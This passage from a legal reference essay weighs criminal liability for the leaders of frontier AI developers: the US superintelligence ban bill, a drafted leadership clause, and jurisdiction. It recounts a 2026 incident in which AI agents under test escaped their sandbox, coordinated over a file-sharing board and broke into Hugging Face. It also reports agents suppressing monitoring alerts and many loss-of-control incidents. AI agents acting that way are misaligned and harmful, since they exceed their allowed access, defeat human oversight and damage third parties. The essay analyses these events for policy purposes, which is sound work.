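Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading developers' present models. It cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also quotes the sponsors' press release, which states that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The press release does not settle the bill's legal meaning, but the bill's text supports Reason's reading, because many existing systems can deceive people and the bill prohibits that capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Tom's Guide's *A new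 bill could ban powerful AI in the US* is right that the bill would not automatically prohibit every chatbot, but the bill could affect the most capable ones immediately.

#### Who could go to prison

The sponsors have described the penalties in broad terms. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes up to 20 years in prison for "persons" who violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions, or attempt to, and a "corporate death penalty" for entities. The release on the bill's introduction, published in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the same wording. Read literally, this wording covers an engineer as much as a chief executive, although Sanders's speeches on the bill are about "Big Tech CEOs" and "oligarchs".

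The bill as introduced seems to be narrower. *Tom's Guide* reports that prison sentences could apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly. *Reason* also reports that recklessness is enough, and refers to policymakers at federally chartered AI companies. These accounts are a better guide than the sponsors' summaries because they are more specific and describe a later text. By these accounts, an ordinary employee of a chartered company would be in neither group, while a person working outside any company would be liable for a reckless violation whatever their position.

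If so, the bill contains a partial leadership clause. It protects employees of the companies most likely to build the prohibited systems, but not independent researchers or hobbyists, who have no superiors to hold responsible instead. Some employees of AI companies publicly support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. Prosecutors would want people like them as witnesses, and employees who face no charge can testify more freely.

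The protection may not extend to accomplices. Under a general federal statute, anyone who aids or abets a federal crime can be punished as a principal, even if only certain people can commit that crime directly. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an oil company's tax manager for helping a revenue official to accept illegal gifts, an offence that only an official could commit directly. An AI engineer's lawyers would rely on *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), which concerned a bribery law that lists the kinds of people it covers. A federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not use accomplice or conspiracy charges to reach a foreign national outside the list, because Congress had chosen to leave such people out. The engineer's liability would then depend on whether a court thought Congress had also chosen to leave out employees. An express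 rule like article 25(3 bis) would remove the doubt.

Recklessness in American criminal law normally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A chief executive who approved a release after reading that the model could help design a biological weapon would be in serious danger of conviction. An executive who had arranged not to see the test results could argue under the bill that he was unaware of the risk, an argument that would fail under the *Park* doctrine. The bill would therefore require more proof than American food law, but less than the Rome Statute requires for aggression.

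The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon, and it has no leadership clause. But everyone who knowingly joins a project to build a nuclear weapon can see what it is, whereas an AI developer's employees may work on an ordinary product for months before tests reveal a prohibited ability. That is a good reason to spare employees who did not know of the ability from liability, but a weaker one for sparing those who carry on after they find out.

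#### Where the bill stands, and what may follow it

The Senate version is S. 5493, and Tom's Guide reports that the bill is still in committee. It is unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities, as the Los Angeles Times noted when the sponsors unveiled it. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said it might attract Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason objects that this bill uses the term only once and never defines it, which a criminal law on the subject would have to do.

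In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. No bill or draft treaty yet appears to create an AI offence that only the executives of frontier developers can commit.

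### The offences compared

The table compares these offences and proposals with the crime of aggression. For the American bill, it lists the defendants that Tom's Guide describes.

| Offence or proposal | Possible defendants | Conduct or outcome | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime of aggression | Only people who control or direct a state's action, even as accomplices | Outcome: a state must commit an act of aggression | Intent, and knowledge of the facts |
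| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Officers with power to prevent or correct the breach, along with employees who commit it | Conduct: a breach of the rules, even if it harms nobody | None for a first offence |
| Section 36 | Senior managers as principals, and possibly others as accomplices | Outcome: the bank must fail | Awareness of the risk, with conduct far below the expected standard |
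| Ecocide (2021 definition) | Anyone | Conduct: the damage need not follow | Knowledge that severe damage is substantially likely |
| Postericide | Anyone | Conduct fit to bring about near extinction | Intent or recklessness |
| Pearce's treaty penalties | Mainly companies | Conduct: breach of a moratorium | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals | Conduct: developing, possessing, funding or deploying a prohibited system | Recklessness |

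Aggression and section 36, the two offences that only leaders can commit as principals, both require an outcome. A court can trace a war or a bank failure back to decisions by a few people, often using minutes of their meetings. Risk is harder to attribute, because it may build up through the work of hundreds of employees before anyone at the top decides anything. That may be why anyone can commit the offences in the international proposals. The American bill comes closest to an exception, since it would punish company decision-makers before any harm occurred. This is possible because the bill would prohibit building or deploying a system with listed abilities, which someone in the company has usually approved.

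## A leadership clause for frontier AI developers, drafted and tested

The simplest way to see whether the aggression clause would work for the people who run AI companies is to adapt it and apply it to particular cases. The following text is an illustration written for this reference, and no government, court or scholar has proposed it.

> 1. Only a person in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct a frontier developer's decision to train, release or keep running a frontier model can commit this offence.
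> 2. The rules on attempting, ordering, inducing, assisting or otherwise taking part in the offence apply only to such a person.

The clause limits who can be guilty but does not define the criminal conduct. The tests below assume that a treaty requires certain safeguards for frontier models, and that the crime consists of knowingly training, releasing or running such a model without them. No such treaty exists, which is a bigger problem for an AI risk crime than anything in the clause's wording.

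### The wording

Half of the first paragraph comes from article 8 bis. "In a position" describes a power someone holds, whether or not they use it. A chief executive on holiday when a deputy releases a model is still in a position to control the release. A prosecutor would also have to prove that he took part in the decision or knowingly let it stand.

The word "effectively" requires a court to look past titles. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal power to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left. The board formally controlled the company throughout. A judge applying the clause to a decision OpenAI made that month would have had to determine whose instructions people were actually following.

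That question also suggests a workable meaning for "control", which article 8 bis leaves undefined. A person would control the decision if he could make it or overrule it, alone or with others, by instructions that the developer's staff would in practice obey. A cloud company can stop a training run by switching off the machines, and engineers can stop one by walking out, but neither would have control under this definition because neither gives the developer orders. "Direct" would then cover someone who runs the operation under a general approval, such as a head of research who is free to decide what to train. The treaty should include both definitions.

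The new words replace "the political or military action of a State". The clause covers both companies and government laboratories, since either can be a frontier developer. It names three decisions because a model can do harm at more than one stage. Training can produce dangerous behaviour before anyone outside has used the model. Release includes publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after which the developer cannot take the model back. "Keep running" covers internal testing. It also covers a leader who learns of a danger after approving the model and does nothing, much as the High Command judges thought a policy maker could be guilty through silence.

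The term "frontier model" needs a threshold. The American superintelligence bill uses a fixed amount of computation, but developers keep learning to build more capable models with the same amount, so any such number will become outdated. Defendants are also entitled to know in advance whether their model counts. A treaty could let experts revise the threshold, with each revision applying only to later decisions.

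### Whether to protect accomplices

Paragraph 2 copies article 25(3 bis), so a prosecutor cannot charge an engineer as the chief executive's accomplice. But it also protects people with a weaker claim to protection, such as an investor who knowingly pays for a forbidden training run. The investor is nobody's subordinate and may profit enormously from the run.

Drafters could limit paragraph 2 to the developer's own employees. Outsiders would then face the Rome Statute's ordinary rule on assistance, under which a helper must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. This narrower version is better if the aim is only to spare researchers. The wider version, which also covers outsiders, would be easier to negotiate because governments that host cloud companies and investment funds would resist exposing them to liability. The tests below use the wider version.

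Both versions leave a gap. If a safety lead hides alarming test results from the chief executive, who then approves the model, neither is guilty, because the safety lead lacks the required position and the chief executive lacks the required knowledge. A separate offence of falsifying or concealing safety results, which anyone could commit, would close this gap.

### Who controls a frontier developer

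Three American companies show how differently developers arrange power over these decisions. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive. In 2025 he owned roughly 13 per cent of the company but held about 61 per cent of the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. He can choose the whole board, so a court could easily identify him as the person in control.

OpenAI has no equivalent. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the operating company's directors, although it then held only about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Altman reportedly received no shares in the restructuring, which shows that control may have little to do with ownership. State officials had to clear the restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face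 hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement with California that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in the company. According to court documents reported in 2025, Google's stake of about 14 per cent came with no votes and no board seat.

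In each company, the largest funder, those with the formal power to appoint directors and those who run the laboratory day to day may be different people. Meta is the only company where one man clearly controls both the votes and the management.

### Eight people and one model

Suppose a developer trains and runs a model without the safeguards the treaty requires, and all eight people below know it. The table applies the clause's "control or direct" test to each of them, along with three rival tests. Hajdin's reading depends on whether the person's contribution to the policy was indispensable. The "shape or influence" standard comes from the High Command case. The *Park* test, from American food and drug law, depends on whether the person had the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation. None of these tests comes from a case about AI, so the verdicts are analogies.

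| Person | "Control or direct" | Hajdin's reading | "Shape or influence" | *Park* test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who approves the model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Board member who votes for it | Covered if the board really decides | Covered only if the vote was needed | Covered | Doubtful |
| Controlling shareholder with no post | Covered if managers follow his instructions | Covered only if his influence was decisive | Covered | Probably not covered |
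| Chief scientist who approves a training run | Covered if nobody else has to confirm it | Covered if the run needed his approval | Covered | Covered |
| Safety lead who signs off | Covered only with a binding veto | Covered if the model needed the signature | Covered | Covered if able to stop the breach |
| Cloud supplier or investor | Not covered | Covered only if indispensable to the decision | Possibly covered | Not covered |
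| Minister who orders a state project | Covered | Covered | Covered | Meets the test, though the cases concern companies |
| Staff engineer | Not covered | Very rarely covered | Not covered | Covered if prevention was part of the job |

A board member is hard to classify because boards do not usually approve individual training runs. If management decides on a run and tells the directors afterwards, they can dismiss the chief executive but have no say in the run itself. Once the board has been told that a forbidden run is going on, its power to dismiss should be enough to bring the board as a whole under the clause, because letting the run continue is also a decision. An individual director shares that power with colleagues, as ministers in a cabinet do. A director who votes to stop the run and is outvoted should not be liable, whatever his position, because he did not take part in the decision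 to continue.

The case of a controlling shareholder tests the word "effectively". If a founder like Zuckerberg gave up his posts but kept his votes, he could still replace any director who defied him, so his instructions would probably settle the matter and the clause would cover him. It would not cover a passive heir with the same votes who had never spoken to the company's managers, unless they told him about the run and he told them to carry on. This distinction is right because only the founder runs the company.

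The clause works most awkwardly for the safety lead. A safety lead with a binding veto controls the decision and can be guilty of the crime. If the role is only advisory, liability falls on the people above. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise safety staff to refuse the veto, which would leave the company less safe. This risk is limited, because a veto-holder who refuses to sign commits no offence, and one who signs in reliance on honest but mistaken tests lacks the necessary knowledge. A treaty could also require the veto, so that a company could not bargain it away.

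Suppliers and investors fall outside the "control or direct" test even when the training run could not have happened without them. Calderon-Meza points out in *Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* that the Krupp prosecutors charged men in high economic positions as accessories to crimes against peace. Article 25(3 bis) would now rule out that charge unless the men met the leadership test. Hajdin's reading would cover a sole supplier of chips whose promise of delivery determined whether the run went ahead, and a "shape or influence" test would cover an investor who sat in on the planning.

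The minister fits the original clause best of the eight. He directs a state body, and his state would be breaching the treaty if the treaty bound states. If a government nationalised its leading laboratories, an AI risk crime would resemble aggression much more closely.

The *Park* test covers an engineer whose job included stopping the breach. In a large laboratory, that could mean the on-call staff who respond to alerts from test environments. About two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked another firm, such staff at the company let a test continue.

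### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped their isolated environment and used a file-sharing system as a message board. About 700 of the 1,200 agents using the board joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

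A prosecutor would want to know who at OpenAI had seen what before the attack. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a team noticed signs of trouble in May. Axios reports a further alert in June in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Reuters dates the first probing of Hugging Face to 13 May in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times.

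| Date in 2026 | Event | Knowledge inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face | The company missed it at the time, according to the researcher who later found it |
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | Responders traced it to the agents, and on-call staff let the test continue |
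| 5 July | The security team opened an incident, made repairs and let tests resume | Leaders of the response did not know of the message board |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents escaped again and attacked Hugging Face | The company did not know |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert led investigators to the agents, and OpenAI disclosed its role | Senior management and then the public knew |

Altman would easily meet the leadership test, as would whoever decides what OpenAI trains and on what terms. Proving knowledge would be much harder. In the published accounts, the early warnings reached an internal team, on-call staff and the managers of one security response. The accounts do not show that a top executive knew of the escapes before 19 July. Nobody meant the agents to attack, and OpenAI calls what they did "dangerous actions that no human directed". The mental standard for aggression requires intent and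 knowledge of the facts, so no executive would be guilty of the attack under that standard.

A leadership crime could, however, cover other choices that OpenAI's leaders made. Somebody with authority decided to test models for hacking ability under reduced safeguards, and to let some of them work on the tasks for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. California's lawsuit of 16 November relies on this kind of decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory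 has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The leadership clause would guarantee acquittals if the crime were attacking another company's computers, because it covers only the developer's leaders, who were the last to learn of the attack. It would fit much better if the crime were running a dangerous model without the required containment. A prosecutor would then have to prove that an executive approved the test and knew the safeguards were missing, but not that anyone foresaw the break-in.

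When the executive knew also matters. An executive who kept a similar model running in May could honestly have called escapes of this kind a theoretical worry, but nobody at the top of the company could say that after 21 July. Bonta's complaint also cites an October OpenAI report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC, reports that the complaint alleges the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing and had made only 27 of them public. If that is proved, the main concern would be the "keep running" part of the clause.

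In the incident, warnings reached on-call staff and went no further. A law that punishes only leaders who know gives companies no reason to pass bad news upwards, and the clause's wording alone cannot fix that. The chairman of the aggression negotiations saw a similar danger in rewarding wilful blindness. A treaty could require developers to report any escape to a named executive within a day, and make it an offence for that executive not to have a system for such reports. The *Park* doctrine addresses the same problem by not requiring knowledge, which would be hard to justify for so grave a crime.

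For now the law responds in other ways. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. Florida's civil suit over ChatGPT, which is unrelated to the attack, names both the company and Altman as defendants (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

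### What the clause has in its favour

People who build frontier models often say in public that the work is dangerous. Kapko reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If knowingly contributing to a grave risk were a crime that anyone could commit, such statements would be confessions, and researchers would be safest if they stopped discussing risk. A leadership clause removes that threat for nearly all employees. It also lets each of them know in advance whether the law applies to them. A test based on influence could not do this in a company where a junior researcher's good argument may change the plan.

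Sparing researchers would also help prosecutors, since the people who saw the warnings in May and June would be the most important witnesses in any case about July. Hajdin similarly argues that excluding followers from the crime of aggression may make it easier to convict leaders who would otherwise avoid responsibility. He notes that the German delegation recognised this in 1997.

The clause also places blame on the people who decide how a company uses its resources. An engineer can ask for better monitoring, but only someone senior can move computing power from training to monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more compute resources" in reading its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company could have done this earlier, but nobody on call on 27 June had the power to make that decision.

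An opinion article on Common Dreams argues for personal criminal liability for AI executives by comparing them with drunk drivers, whom courts punish for the danger even if they reach home safely. The comparison explains well why a conduct offence is fair. But the head of an AI laboratory has no agreed limit to check in advance, as drivers do for blood alcohol.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is the "problem of many hands", which Coco (2026) describes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. Programmers, engineers, companies, soldiers and politicians all contribute to a system, so it is hard to pick out one responsible person. He adds that the systems are often too opaque for anyone to foresee what they will do, which makes intent hard to prove. He is writing about crimes such as an AI-guided strike on a school, where a court works backwards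 from the harm. A crime of running a model without required safeguards avoids part of the problem, because the court starts with a decision that a company has usually recorded. Part of it remains, since a laboratory may start hundreds of runs a month and no executive approves each one. British banking law addresses this by making firms name their senior managers in advance. A treaty could require a developer to register one person who answers for each frontier model, while the word "effectively" would still cover anyone who gave that person orders.

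A company that wanted to protect its executives might also spread approval over committees, put training in a subsidiary with an obedient director, or move the run to a country outside the treaty. The word "effectively" in the clause covers the subsidiary, because whoever instructs its director would be the person effectively in control. Committees are harder to cover, because if five of them each approve a fifth of the decision, every member can argue that nobody was in control. The footnote to the Elements of Crimes that allows several people to share the necessary position would help, but only if they decided together. No wording of a leadership clause can prevent relocation, which is a matter of jurisdiction.

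The protection for investors is harder to defend. Their money makes training possible and their expectations may push a company to hurry, but the clause covers them only if they give orders. States could create a separate offence of financing, as they did for terrorism in a 1999 treaty. They would probably define it narrowly, since pension funds hold shares in most of the companies concerned. Ordinary shareholders should plainly be immune, because they learn of a training run from the news or not at all.

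The last objection is to exempting all staff. A soldier's refusal seldom stops a war, which is a strong reason not to punish him for taking part. Engineers at a frontier developer have far more power. OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal by threatening to resign, and the same threat could presumably stop a training run. Exempting all staff takes away one reason to make that threat. An engineer can also leave without facing a court martial, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, when he publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

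This objection is strong enough to justify punishing a researcher who knowingly designed a way round the safeguards. It does not justify exposing the whole staff to prosecution, because fear of prosecution can also make people hide what they know. Employees have other reasons to keep quiet. The News' *Sam Altman faces new legal risks as OpenAI uncovers hacks*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI parted with three researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, and that the founder of an organisation for AI whistleblowers called this concerning. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on confidential data. A legal right to refuse work on a forbidden model, and to report it to a regulator without losing one's job, would encourage more employees to refuse than the threat of prison would.

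### The rule that does not exist

The crime of aggression punishes leaders for breaking a prohibition that already bound their states. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has forbidden states to use force against one another since 1945. The book chapter *Aggression and Atrocity* treats one state's breach of its duties to another as the core of the crime, and observes that the individual leader's responsibility depends on that breach. An AI risk crime would have no comparable breach to depend on, because no treaty forbids a state to build a frontier model or to let a company build one.

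The nearest existing rules are too general for a judge to decide that a particular release was a manifest violation. Under customary international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other countries. Courts developed this duty mainly in pollution cases, and it is unsettled whether it covers AI. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not prohibit any training run.

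History suggests that states have to agree on a rule among themselves before individuals can be convicted. In 1928 most of the world's states renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which provided no punishment. The defendants at Nuremberg objected that aggressive war had not been a crime when they waged it. The judges relied heavily on the Pact to reject that objection, and many lawyers have found their reasoning weak. A court that convicted an AI executive with no earlier rule between states would have an even weaker answer to the same objection. The Rome Statute also forbids convicting anyone for conduct that was not a crime within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction at the time.

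One reply is that the rule between states matters less than it seems. Dannenbaum argues in *Why Have We Criminalized Aggressive War?* that aggressive war is criminal because it involves killing without justification, not because it wrongs the attacked state. By the same reasoning, an AI risk crime could exist because it is wrong to endanger people's lives, even if governments had no obligations to each other on AI. Genocide is likewise criminal because of what it does to its victims. This argument is persuasive about why the conduct deserves punishment, but Dannenbaum accepts that whether a war is criminally aggressive ordinarily depends on a wrong between states, so his account still needs the UN Charter to separate criminal wars from lawful ones. An AI crime needs such a rule even more, because experts disagree about which models are dangerous, whereas almost anyone can recognise an invasion.

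States would first have to promise that their own laboratories will not train, release or run a frontier model without agreed safeguards, and that they will not let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. The closest precedent is the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its parties promise never to make chemical weapons and must extend the ban, through their own criminal law, to people on their territory and to their nationals abroad.

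The first safeguards should be ones a court can check. A rule such as "Do not create a grave risk of catastrophe" would leave the judges to choose between rival experts. Records could show whether a developer had followed the rule "Do not run a model that can break into computer systems unless it is cut off from the internet and someone is watching it", which also covers what went wrong in July 2026. Rules this specific would miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The treaty's parties could add safeguards when new dangers came to light, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 2019 when they added Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals.

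Even then, the crime would differ in structure from aggression. A head of government who orders an invasion makes his own state break the UN Charter, whereas a chief executive who orders a forbidden training run makes his company break a rule, and his state is at fault only if it failed to stop him. The treaty would therefore have to apply its safeguards directly to developers, so that their leaders could be charged with directing a breach. Of the people on the list, only the minister who orders a state project fits the aggression model without this change.

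### Whose executives a court could try

If states added an AI risk crime to the Rome Statute, its reach would depend on which jurisdiction rules they chose. The table compares three sets of rules for a case that the UN Security Council has not referred. The first column applies the rule for genocide and war crimes to every member. The second applies article 121(5) literally, so a member that has not accepted the new crime is exempt. The third copies the aggression rules in article 15 bis, as the Court's members narrowed them in 2017. "Accepting member" means a member that has ratified the new crime and, in the third column, has not opted out.

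| Executive and place of the training run | Ordinary rule | Article 121(5) | Aggression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, in the United States | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| Chinese, in China | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| American, in an accepting member | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| National of an accepting member, in the United States | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
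| National of a member that has not accepted, in an accepting member | Jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| National of an accepting member, in an accepting member | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |

The first two rows cover most of the people who matter, because the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which are outside the Rome Statute. No version of the rules would give the Court power over an American executive who trained a model in Texas. The aggression model makes a difference in the third and fourth rows. Developers build data centres in many countries and recruit from all of them. An ordinary rule would therefore apply to an American company that trained its model in a member state, or a Canadian who ran a laboratory in California, but the aggression model would exempt both.

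Territorial jurisdiction could be harder to establish for an AI crime than for aggression, because an invasion takes place in the country under attack as well as in the capital where leaders planned it. In 2018 ICC judges applied similar logic to the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, which is not a member of the court. They held that they had jurisdiction because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, which is a member. If an AI crime required actual harm, the country where the harm occurred could provide the same link. If creating the danger were enough, the whole crime might take place in the developer's offices and data centres, even though people everywhere were at risk. Drafters who wanted jurisdiction to extend to the countries at risk would have to write that link into the definition.

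Of the larger powers that belong to the Court, the United Kingdom and France have the most to lose from a clause covering AI developers. Google DeepMind is based in London and the French developer Mistral AI in Paris. Neither country appears to have ratified the Kampala amendments, and both insisted in 2017 and again in 2025 that a state's leaders should not face trial for aggression without its consent. They would have at least as much reason to ask for the same protection for companies they regard as national assets. If they got it, a British executive of DeepMind would be as protected from the Court as an American one unless the United Kingdom consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

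The Security Council could in theory refer a case against anyone, but the United States and China would probably veto any referral of their own developers. The power would matter mainly for laboratories in countries that no permanent member would use its veto to protect.

A treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would avoid most of these difficulties by leaving trials to national courts. The United States and China could each promise to prosecute their own executives under an agreed definition, including the leadership clause, without joining the Court. Each would have to trust the other to try the head of its own most valuable company, because inspectors could check whether a data centre was complying but could not make a prosecutor bring charges.
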